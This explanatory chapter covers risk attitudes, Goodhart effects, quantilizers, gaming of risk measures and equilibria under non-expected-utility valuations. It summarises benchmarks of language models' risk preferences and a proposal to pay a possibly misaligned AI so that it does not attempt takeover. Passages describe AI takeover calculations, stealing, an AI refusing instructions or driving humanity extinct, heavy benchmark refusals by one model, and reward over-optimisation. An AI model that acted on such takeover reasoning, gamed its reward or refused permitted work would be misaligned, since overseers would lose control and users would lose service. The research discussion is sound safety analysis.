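In November 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a large set of price-list tests for language models. Nine models from eight companies chose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds of a better or worse outcome. The researchers acknowledge that tests using even odds may miss part of a model's attitude to risk, especially towards the rare extremes that matter most for safety.

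Their stability test used choices between a gamble, with equal chances of 20 game tokens or nothing, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They asked every question 50 times. They also changed the order of the options and the format of the answer, rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, and added 31 sentences that should not affect the choice, such as a note that a financial adviser would review it.

In a separate comparison of fifteen OpenAI models, risk attitudes moved towards neutrality. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's mean payoff is 10 tokens, but 9.49 counts as neutral because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, and a model that gambles rather than take 9 but accepts 10 gets an estimate halfway between. The smallest models at first became more cautious, going from 8.97 tokens in the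 GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Answers also became more stable, and the two trends may have the same cause. A model that calculates the expected value and acts on it will give the same answer however the question is worded. Early models were closer to neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts at once or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. But older models could usually do the arithmetic. In realistic scenarios, they often stated the correct expected value and then chose based on the story instead. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

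Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the main exception. Over repeated runs, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens but did not change theirs. These figures from Mikaelson and colleagues measure deviations, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper describes it as the most stable.

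A player whose risk attitude is stable in one game may have a different attitude at other stakes. Another test used a gamble that paid 50 percent more or less than its mean, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

| Model | Risk premium at a mean of $10 | Risk premium at a mean of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
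| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

The risk premium is the share of the mean that the model gives up to avoid the gamble. It rises with the stakes, but far more slowly than CARA would predict. A premium of 5 percent at 10 dollars implies α = 0.04, which would make the premium at 10 million dollars almost 50 percent. The actual premium at 10 million dollars is 15 percent, which implies an α about 300,000 times smaller. So a value of α that fits these models' small bets would greatly overstate their caution about large ones, while assuming the same percentage premium at all stakes would understate it.

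Some models' risk attitudes also depended on who they were playing for. Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.10 tokens when it played for itself and 7.98 when it played for a person. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 and 7.76, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5 and two others showed no meaningful difference. When the tokens determined something else, such as a person's money or an AI's computing power, 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards the sure amount.

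The models differed more in realistic scenarios. Most stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. In one scenario, an AI could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice reflects whether the model prefers more autonomy and is weak evidence of its attitude to risk. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated autonomy as something to maximise, but both became strongly cautious when the money at stake belonged to a teachers' pension fund.

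The trend towards neutrality has other exceptions. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were more cautious than their predecessors in purely numerical gambles. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Wording seems to explain some of these refusals, since the model refused the autonomy question 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first.

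Training may be one source of models' caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Developers could also make models cautious on purpose. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. This would be a safeguard in case an AI turned out to be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned AI might try to take over, but developers could offer to pay it for cooperating and let it spend the money on its own goals, within limits.

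The AI then has to choose between two lotteries. Suppose it thinks that a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks that, if it cooperates, there is a 51 percent chance that the developers will really pay it x dollars. CARA utility runs from 0 for nothing to at most 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.50. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers to cooperate if

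0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50.

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must exceed 100 log 51 ≈ 393.2, which rounds up to the 394 dollars mentioned earlier. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, that sum equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want at least 98 percent of everything it could gain by taking over.

The same steps work for any chance p of a successful takeover and any chance q of payment. The offer must exceed

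(1/α) log[q/(q − p)],

provided that q is greater than p. More trust makes cooperation cheaper: if the AI were 90 percent sure of payment, 82 dollars would be enough. The formula also shows where the proposal stops working. If the AI thinks success at least as likely as payment, no offer is large enough, so an AI that is nearly certain of victory is likely to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker systems, which are less sure of winning, will probably come first, and that developers could pay those systems to help with safety research.

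Raising α further could make the AI less safe in some ways. Suppose an AI can either steal 10 dollars with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars. It cooperates with α = 0.01 but steals with any α above about 0.07. Extreme caution about losses could also be dangerous in an AI that cared only about human welfare. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that slightly raised the chance of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule one out. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

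Training is also difficult, because nobody can safely let an AI practise on real opportunities to take over. It can practise on small gambles, where its choices are easy to check against the target utility function, but the caution it learned would have to carry over to enormous ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used hypothetical gambles to test whether risk aversion learned from low-stakes choices carries over to astronomically large prizes. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2 percent of the time when offered these prizes. The rate rose to about 70 percent after training on worked answers, 52 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 percent when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity instead. These are large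 increases, but even with the most effective method the model still took the risky option about 30 percent of the time, which is too often for a reliable safeguard.

### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried a less direct method in September 2026. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements describing an agent with CARA preferences and α = 0.01. One copy of a model answered questions with this text in its prompt, and a second copy learned to match it without the text. The training questions were open-ended decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, not the menus of numerical gambles in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

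They tried twelve versions of the constitution on two Qwen models and two Gemma models. For comparison, they trained the same models directly on low-stakes menus in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers;
- tie-training, which replaced 300 of those questions with ones where two or three options were equally good;
- preference training on 600 pairs of CARA and risk-neutral answers.

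The table shows how often each model chose the option that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose. The first four columns of results are averages over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last two show results for new formats, such as questions with probabilities expressed in words or with a budget to divide.

| Model | Untrained | Constitution in prompt | Character training | Best direct training | Character training, new formats | Best direct training, new formats |
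|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% | 89% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 43% | 95% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 89% | 75% | 83% |

On the standard menus, character training nearly matched or exceeded the prompted constitution in the Gemma models but had much less effect in the Qwen models. In the new formats the pattern reversed, and the character-trained Qwen models did far better than the directly trained ones. The instructions may explain part of this, because the constitutions call for a written calculation and only the standard menus required every model to think briefly and show no calculations. The comparison also favours character training somewhat, because each character-training figure comes from whichever of twelve versions did best on the standard menus, while each direct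 method had a single run.

The character-trained Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the standard menus, but it rejected the gamble in all 64 questions where the correct choice was a favourable gamble close to the point of indifference. Asked how much of a budget to put into a gamble, it answered zero every time, although the right answer was never below 8 percent. The same model with the constitution in its prompt accepted all 64 favourable gambles. A test in which the safe option is always correct can't distinguish an α of 0.01 from a refusal to gamble at all, so a price list needs sure amounts both above and below the certainty equivalent.

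Caution also transferred unevenly between goods. In Gemma-4-31B, the rate of CARA choices rose from 23 to 81 percent for computing time, but stayed at 15 percent for lives saved and rose only from 21 to 26 percent for a user's money. The small increase for users' money may be a success, because under the constitution, the model should apply its caution only to its own resources.

The models' general knowledge hardly changed, but all four more often chose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the rate of such choices rose from 33 to 72 percent in Qwen3.8-27B and from 7 to 26 percent in Gemma-4-31B. Part of the rise in the Qwen model came from the training method, since a constitution about a mineral collector with no mention of risk raised its rate to 53 percent. The same constitution did not raise the rate in Gemma-4-31B.

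The models' descriptions of themselves did not predict their choices well. After training, the best Qwen3.8-27B version gave the risk-averse answer to 97 percent of yes-or-no questions about its attitudes but made the CARA choice in only 39 percent of the standard gambles.

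## Correcting for Goodhart effects when outcomes are only estimated

An analyst usually has to estimate the payoffs in a game as well as the players' attitudes to risk. The stag hunt payoffs used so far were exactly 4, 3, 2 or 0, but real hunters would have to estimate them from a few past hunts or from what others told them. Because these estimates contain errors, an agent who always picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose payoff is overestimated. Even a risk-neutral agent therefore needs to know how reliable each estimate is.

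A Goodhart effect is the gap that opens between a measure and the thing it stands for when people choose options to maximise the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control.

### Correcting an estimate

Suppose two options are each estimated to be worth 10. The true values of options like these follow a normal distribution (the prior) with mean 0 and variance 4. The estimation errors are also normal with mean 0, and their variance is 1 for the first option and 4 for the second.

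An estimate of 10 could come from a true value of 10 and no error, or from a lower true value and a positive error. With error variance s, the probability density of a true value v is proportional to

exp(−v²/8 − (10 − v)²/(2s)).

The first term penalises values far from the prior mean, and the second penalises large errors. The expression describes a normal distribution centred on

10 × 4/(4 + s).

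The corrected mean is therefore 8 for the first option and 5 for the second, and a risk-neutral agent should choose the first.

This correction can look like risk aversion because the agent prefers the option with the smaller error, but the two differ when both options look bad. If both estimates are −10, the corrected means might be −8 for the option with the smaller error and −5 for the one with the larger error. The agent should then choose the option with the larger error, because its bad estimate is weaker evidence.

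| Valuation | Estimate 10, error variance 1 | Estimate 10, error variance 4 | Estimate −10, error variance 1 | Estimate −10, error variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected mean | 8 | 5 | −8 | −5 |
| Entropic measure with β = −1, after correction | 7.6 | 4 | −8.4 | −6 |
| Raw estimate minus half the error variance | 9.5 | 8 | −10.5 | −12 |

The second row adds risk aversion. After correction, the true values still have variances of 0.8 and 2, and the agent subtracts half of each. The last row penalises the error variance without correcting the estimate, which leads to the wrong choice when both options look bad. A risk-averse agent therefore needs to correct the estimates before applying a valuation. An analyst who sees someone choose the better-measured option can't conclude that the person is risk-averse.

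In the stag hunt, correcting an estimated payoff can change the threshold belief. Suppose that the payoff of 4 from a successful stag hunt is an estimate with an error variance of 1, and that such payoffs have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The corrected payoff is 3.5, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 3/(3.5 + 1), or about 0.67. A risk-neutral hunter with a belief of 0.65 should hunt hare, although stag has the higher expected payoff under the uncorrected estimate.

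### The optimiser's curse

The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an agent who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the option the agent picks is worth zero.

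Suppose there are 1,000 options whose true values and errors are independent and standard normal. The estimates then have a variance of 2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Since value and error have the same variance, half of this is error on average, and the option's true value averages about 2.3.

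Halving every estimate removes the disappointment but does not change which option looks best. It does change the choice if the agent could take a sure 3 instead, because the highest estimate falls from 4.6 to 2.3. Correction also changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 estimates have an error variance of 1/4 and the other half have an error variance of 4. The option with the highest raw estimate almost always comes from the noisier half and is worth about 1.4 on average. The option with the highest corrected mean usually comes from the less noisy half and is worth about 2.7.

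Corrected means are not subject to the optimizer's curse if the prior and the error variances are right. The agent's choice depends only on the estimates, so once we know the estimates, learning which option the agent chose tells us nothing more about that option's value.

The prior can be estimated from the options themselves. If 1,000 estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis formalises this approach. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that Smith and Winkler used it in their paper, and that he and his colleagues used it in an overlapping paper published a year later.

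The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulations. When one option is much better than the rest, errors rarely affect which one the agent picks.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it. The optimiser's curse is an example of the first, regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. Correction makes the agent's expectations accurate, but with 1,000 options the agent still gets 2.3, while someone who could see the true values would get 3.2.

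Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Suppose a party of n hunters catches n − n²/100 portions, because larger parties scare off more game. Villagers who have only seen parties of up to five might conclude that each hunter adds one portion. This rule predicts 5 portions for a party of five, close to the true catch of 4.75, but it predicts 100 portions for a party of 100, which catches nothing. The best party has 50 hunters, who catch 25 portions. Correcting for the small errors seen in small parties would not reveal this peak.

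The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for, so the readings no longer predict damage in the same way.

In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything.

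Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. Suppose a council funds the hunting parties that forecast the largest catches. A clan that wants funding for its members can teach them to forecast optimistically. The council then mostly funds the clan, even though nobody hunts any better. Before the council started using forecasts, optimism had nothing to do with clan membership, so the council could not have predicted this from past data.

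Incentives can have the same effect. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Van Damme's version of the stag hunt has the same problem, because hare hunters also gain by promising to hunt stag.

### Light and heavy tails

The harm from regressional Goodhart depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

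Suppose a measure is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both standard normal, and an agent accepts only options that measure at least 10. A value of 5 with an error of 5 has a probability density proportional to e^(−25), while a value of 0 with an error of 10 has one proportional to e^(−50). The accepted options therefore tend to combine a high value with a high error, and their average true value is just over 5. Raising the threshold to 100 raises this average to about 50.

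Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 options, while a true value near 10 almost never occurs. Nearly all options that measure at least 10 are therefore ordinary options with a huge error. Their average true value is about 0.3, and it falls to about 0.03 when the agent requires a measured value of at least 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the true value:

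- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the agent demands a higher measure.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value returns to what the agent would have got by choosing at random. (This requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail.)

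Selecting more strongly on an estimate can start to lower the true value of what is chosen while selection is still better than choosing at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call a Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. In one of their examples, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of a large error falls as a power of its size. As the agent becomes more selective, the average true value of the selected options first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average for a random choice. Among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

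A high correlation between the measure and the goal gives little protection against Goodhart effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with power-law errors and a correlation of 0.99, an agent should not select more narrowly than the top 14 percent. With normal errors and the same correlation, by their formula an agent can select the top two in 100 billion before the measure stops being informative, and selecting further does no harm.

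Heavy-tailed errors matter less if the true values have even heavier tails, because an extreme measurement then usually reflects an extreme value. Capping the measure is another way to remove its heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

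### Errors that depend on the true value

The main objection to these theorems is that they assume independence. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary cases, so its errors are likely to be different in unusual ones. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which light tails are not enough. True values are standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The measure is unbiased at every true value and more accurate for the best options than for ordinary ones. Yet almost all extreme measurements now come from ordinary options, because only these have errors. The average true value approaches 1 as the agent demands more, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the ordinary options, those closest to 1 are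 the most likely to pass a high threshold.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. For a normal goal with variance a, a normal error with variance b and a covariance of c between them, the average true value of options that measure at least m is close to

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

when m is large. With c = 0, this is the earlier correction. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps a + c positive, so more selection always raises the true value. They call this case benign, because the measure gradually stops being informative among the top options but the goal keeps improving. Without that assumption, even normal errors can do harm. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and options that measure about 100 are worth about −25 on average.

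Their second example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true value is near its minimum of zero. The error is always at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds x falls as 1/x^k. Among options with an error above m, the average true value is 1/m^k. With m = 10, this is 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3. The lighter tail (k = 3) therefore does more harm, the opposite of what happens with independent errors.

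El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a heavier tail when the true value is worse. As the agent becomes more selective, the average true value of what it selects falls without limit.

Checking whether a measure has light tails is therefore not enough. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. But an earlier study had found that optimising for such scores eventually made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors in the scores are not independent of the answers' true quality.

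### Quantilizers

If an agent can't tell where its estimates will fail, it can stay close to behaviour that people already trust. When companies train language models on reward scores, they often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the new behaviour to its probability under the original.

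Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty does not work when the measure is heavy-tailed. Suppose the measure exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the original behaviour. Raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent increases the average measure by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of exceeding a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. Using still more extreme outcomes can make the penalty as small as one likes for the same increase in the average.

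A quantilizer instead limits how many times more probable any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it works as follows:

1. Choose a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one.
2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the trusted distribution.
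4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total trusted probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. Q(a) is therefore D(a)/q for these actions and zero for the others. (If an action falls on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

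Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected cost is thus at most 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. This holds for every cost function, so the designer does not need to know what the estimates leave out. No other rule with the same guarantee has higher estimated utility. If a rule gave any action a probability above D(a)/q, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound, so the best rule gives the top-ranked actions the maximum probability.

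The drawback is that the agent often passes over the best option. Suppose one of the 1,000 options from before, all equally likely under the trusted distribution, has a hidden loss of 20. In the worst case, that option also looks best.

| Share q | Average true value before the hidden cost | Expected hidden cost, worst case | Net value, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (best-looking option only) | 2.3 | 20 | −17.7 |
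| 0.01 | 1.9 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 (trusted distribution) | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

A quantilizer guards against errors in its estimates, but it is not risk-averse. It ignores how widely an action's payoffs are spread, and its random choice of action adds some spread.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If the hidden cost were 200, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have a worst-case net value of −0.8. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Large harms and large benefits may cancel out in the trusted distribution, but a quantilizer could make the harms up to 1/q times as likely without doing the same for the benefits.

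The summary also mentions repeated choices as a weakness. An agent that makes two separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and ten choices can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely. The agent could avoid this by quantilizing over whole sequences, but it would then get less benefit from each choice.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the estimates can understate the true value. If there is a limit only on how much they can overstate it, either maximising the estimates or copying the trusted behaviour gives a better guarantee. If neither error is limited, only copying gives any guarantee.

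Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simple video-game and robot tasks with flawed scores. In all three, they did better than agents trained to maximise those scores. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two, they did slightly worse than imitation, even in the pinball game, where the theoretical guarantee applied.

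### How far to optimise

In the table above, a moderate amount of selection gives the best guarantee. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law, about AI agents that maximise an imperfect reward. Unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe and do worse than the best policy available without that information. But if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, even a modest amount of information lets it do better than that policy.

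A designer who wants to use this result must know where to stop optimising. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate this point in advance, because it depends on a gap between the objective and the designer's intentions that the designer can't describe mathematically. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation. The tail theorems support the claim that the point is hard to locate, since two measures that look equally good in ordinary cases can fail at very different points. Maier and colleagues also consider harmful over-optimisation the plausible default, but the theorems show only that it is possible. How common it is depends on the errors in real measures, and there is still little evidence about these.

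### Gaming a risk measure

Replacing the mean with a more cautious valuation does not prevent Goodhart effects, because people can optimise for that valuation too. Value-at-Risk, the payoff at a cut-off near the bottom of the distribution, is especially vulnerable. For example, a bank could pay a little to exchange a 5 percent chance of losing 10 for a 0.9 percent chance of losing 60.

| Position | Mean | Value-at-Risk, 1 percent | Tail average, worst 2.5 percent |
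|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing 10 | −0.50 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.9% chance of losing 60 | −0.54 | 0 | −21.6 |
| The same position if the chance is really 1.1% | −0.66 | −60 | −26.4 |

The exchange makes the mean slightly worse and more than doubles the average loss in the tail, but Value-at-Risk now shows no risk. A regulator who used Value-at-Risk to set capital requirements would reward the bank for hiding its losses beyond the cut-off. If the regulator instead used the tail average, which regulators call expected shortfall, the bank would have to hold more capital.

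The last row shows a second problem. If the bank has slightly underestimated the probability of the large loss, its true Value-at-Risk is −60 instead of 0, while the tail average changes only from −21.6 to −26.4. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) prove in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* that this pattern is general. They compare the risk a firm thinks it has after optimising its position with the risk it actually has if its model is slightly wrong. Under broad conditions, a position that minimises Value-at-Risk has a jump exactly at the cut-off, so a tiny model error can produce a large gap between the two. The gap is generally small for expected shortfall.

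Earlier researchers judged Value-at-Risk the more robust measure because they applied both measures to the same position. Embrechts and colleagues object that banks choose different positions depending on which measure the regulator uses.

Wang gives two examples from before the 2008 financial crisis. The Swiss bank UBS noticed that its risk systems treated top-rated securities backed by pools of debt as almost riskless, although these securities paid extra interest. Between February 2006 and September 2007, it increased its holdings of them more than tenfold. The insurer AIG sold protection against losses on similar securities, and in August 2007 the head of the unit responsible said it was hard to imagine losing a single dollar on those deals. Both firms accepted a small chance of a huge loss in return for small, steady gains, as a bank that minimised Value-at-Risk would. But the examples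 do not show that Value-at-Risk rules caused this behaviour, since the firms may have misjudged the probabilities.

Expected shortfall does not protect against misjudgements that large. If the bank in the table believed the chance of losing 60 was 0.01 percent instead of 0.9 percent, it would report a tail average of −0.24, and the position would look almost as safe as it does under Value-at-Risk.

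## Finding the equilibria when players score distributions

A valuation determines a player's best action given a belief about what the other hunter will do. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best reply to the other's. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria of the stag hunt when players prefer more to less, because a hunter who is certain of the other's action compares sure payoffs, so attitudes to risk make no difference. Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, make the same point about pure equilibria in general, where nobody randomises.

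In a mixed equilibrium, part of the risk a player faces comes from the player's own randomising. Some games have only mixed equilibria, and those equilibria can disappear under several of the valuations described earlier.

### The step in Nash's proof that can fail

Nash's proof looks for a combination of strategies that is a best reply to itself. For any combination x, let B(x) be the set of combinations in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies in x. An equilibrium is an x that belongs to B(x). A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani shows that such an x exists under these conditions:

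- The set of strategies is closed and bounded, and contains every mixture of any two of its members.
- Every x has a best reply, and if a series of best replies approaches a limit, the limit is a best reply too.
- Any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply.

Mixed strategies form the kind of set that a fixed-point proof of equilibrium requires. As long as a player's valuation never jumps when probabilities change slightly, best replies exist, and a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the opponents' strategies. Whether mixtures of best replies are also best replies depends on the shape of the valuation.

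Suppose that actions a and b are both worth v, the most the player can get. Under expected utility, playing a with probability s and b otherwise is worth sv + (1 − s)v = v, so every mixture is also a best reply. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, explains that the proof that an equilibrium exists still works if the valuation is only quasi-concave in probabilities. This means that a mixture of two lotteries is never worth less than the worse of the two, so any mixture of a and b is worth at least v.

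The proof fails if the valuation is strictly convex in probabilities, so that a mixture of two different lotteries is worth less than the weighted average of their values. A player who is indifferent between strategies a and b then prefers either one to any mixture of them. As the opponent's probabilities change, the player's best reply jumps from a to b without passing through the mixtures in between.

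Concavity in probabilities is easy to confuse with concavity in money. Square-root utility is concave in money, but its expected value is linear in probabilities. Variance is concave in probabilities, as a formula for mixtures shows. If two lotteries have means m₁ and m₂, and a player takes the first with probability s, the variance of the mixture is

s Var₁ + (1 − s) Var₂ + s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term is the extra risk the player creates by randomising. Subtracting variance from the mean therefore gives a convex valuation, and adding it gives a concave one.

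| Valuation | Value of mixing two equally good actions | Does every finite game have an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, expected utility, entropic measure | The same | Yes |
| Mean plus variance | The same or higher | Yes |
| Mean minus variance | The same or lower | No |
| Tail average | The same or lower | No |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | The same or lower | No |
| Value-at-Risk, average of worst and best payoffs | The same, but values can jump | No |

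### Why a tail average discourages mixing

By the earlier formula, the tail average at level α is the largest value of t − (1/α)E[max(t − X, 0)] over all targets t. For a fixed t, this expression is an ordinary average, so it is linear in probabilities, and its value for a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of its values for each. The best target for the mixture may not be the best for either lottery alone, so at that target each lottery's value is at most its own tail average. The mixture's tail average is therefore at most the weighted average of the two lotteries' tail averages, which makes the valuation convex.

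In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter might score a distribution by the average of its worst 40 percent of outcomes and believe that the other will hunt stag with probability 0.8. Stag then yields 0 with probability 0.2 and 4 otherwise, so its worst 40 percent is half zeros and half fours, which average 2. Hare always yields 2, so it is also worth 2. If the hunter tosses a coin between them, the worst 40 percent consists of a 10 percent chance of 0 and a 30 percent chance of 2, which averages 1.5, so the hunter would rather choose either action outright.

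Two such hunters still have the pure equilibria, but no longer the mixed one. In a game with no pure equilibria, such players would have no equilibrium.

### A game without an equilibrium

Crawford's example is a zero-sum game with two players, here called Row and Column. The table shows how much Column pays Row.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 1 | 0 |
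| **Row plays down** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose Column is risk-neutral and Row uses rank-dependent utility with r(p) = p² and linear utility, a valuation that never favours a dominated lottery. No pure equilibrium exists. If Row plays up, Column plays right to avoid paying, so Row switches to down, Column switches to left, and Row switches back to up.

In a mixed equilibrium, Column would have to be indifferent between left and right. If Row plays up with probability x, Column expects to lose x by playing left and 2(1 − x) by playing right. These are equal only at x = 2/3, so Row would have to play up two thirds of the time.

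Row will never randomize between up and down. If Column plays left with probability q, up is worth q² to Row and down is worth 2(1 − q)². Both are worth 0.343 at q ≈ 0.586. At that q, playing up two thirds of the time gives Row a 0.529 chance of at least 1 and a 0.138 chance of 2, which is worth 0.529² + 0.138² ≈ 0.30, so Row prefers either action alone. At any other q, one action is strictly better than the other and than any mixture. An equilibrium would require Row to randomize, so the game has none.

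The exception is when both prizes are equal. If the 2 were a 1 and Column played left half the time, Row would win 1 with probability one half whatever Row did. Randomising would not change the distribution of payoffs, so Row would be willing to do it.

### How often equilibria disappear

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, show that such failures are common. They prove that a player with a strictly convex valuation never randomises in equilibrium, except in games where two of the player's actions can produce the same distribution of payoffs. That cannot happen if the player's payoffs are all different, as they almost always are after a small random change to each one. If all players have strictly convex valuations and distinct payoffs, only pure equilibria are possible. About 63 percent of large random games have a pure equilibrium, so about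 37 percent have no equilibrium.

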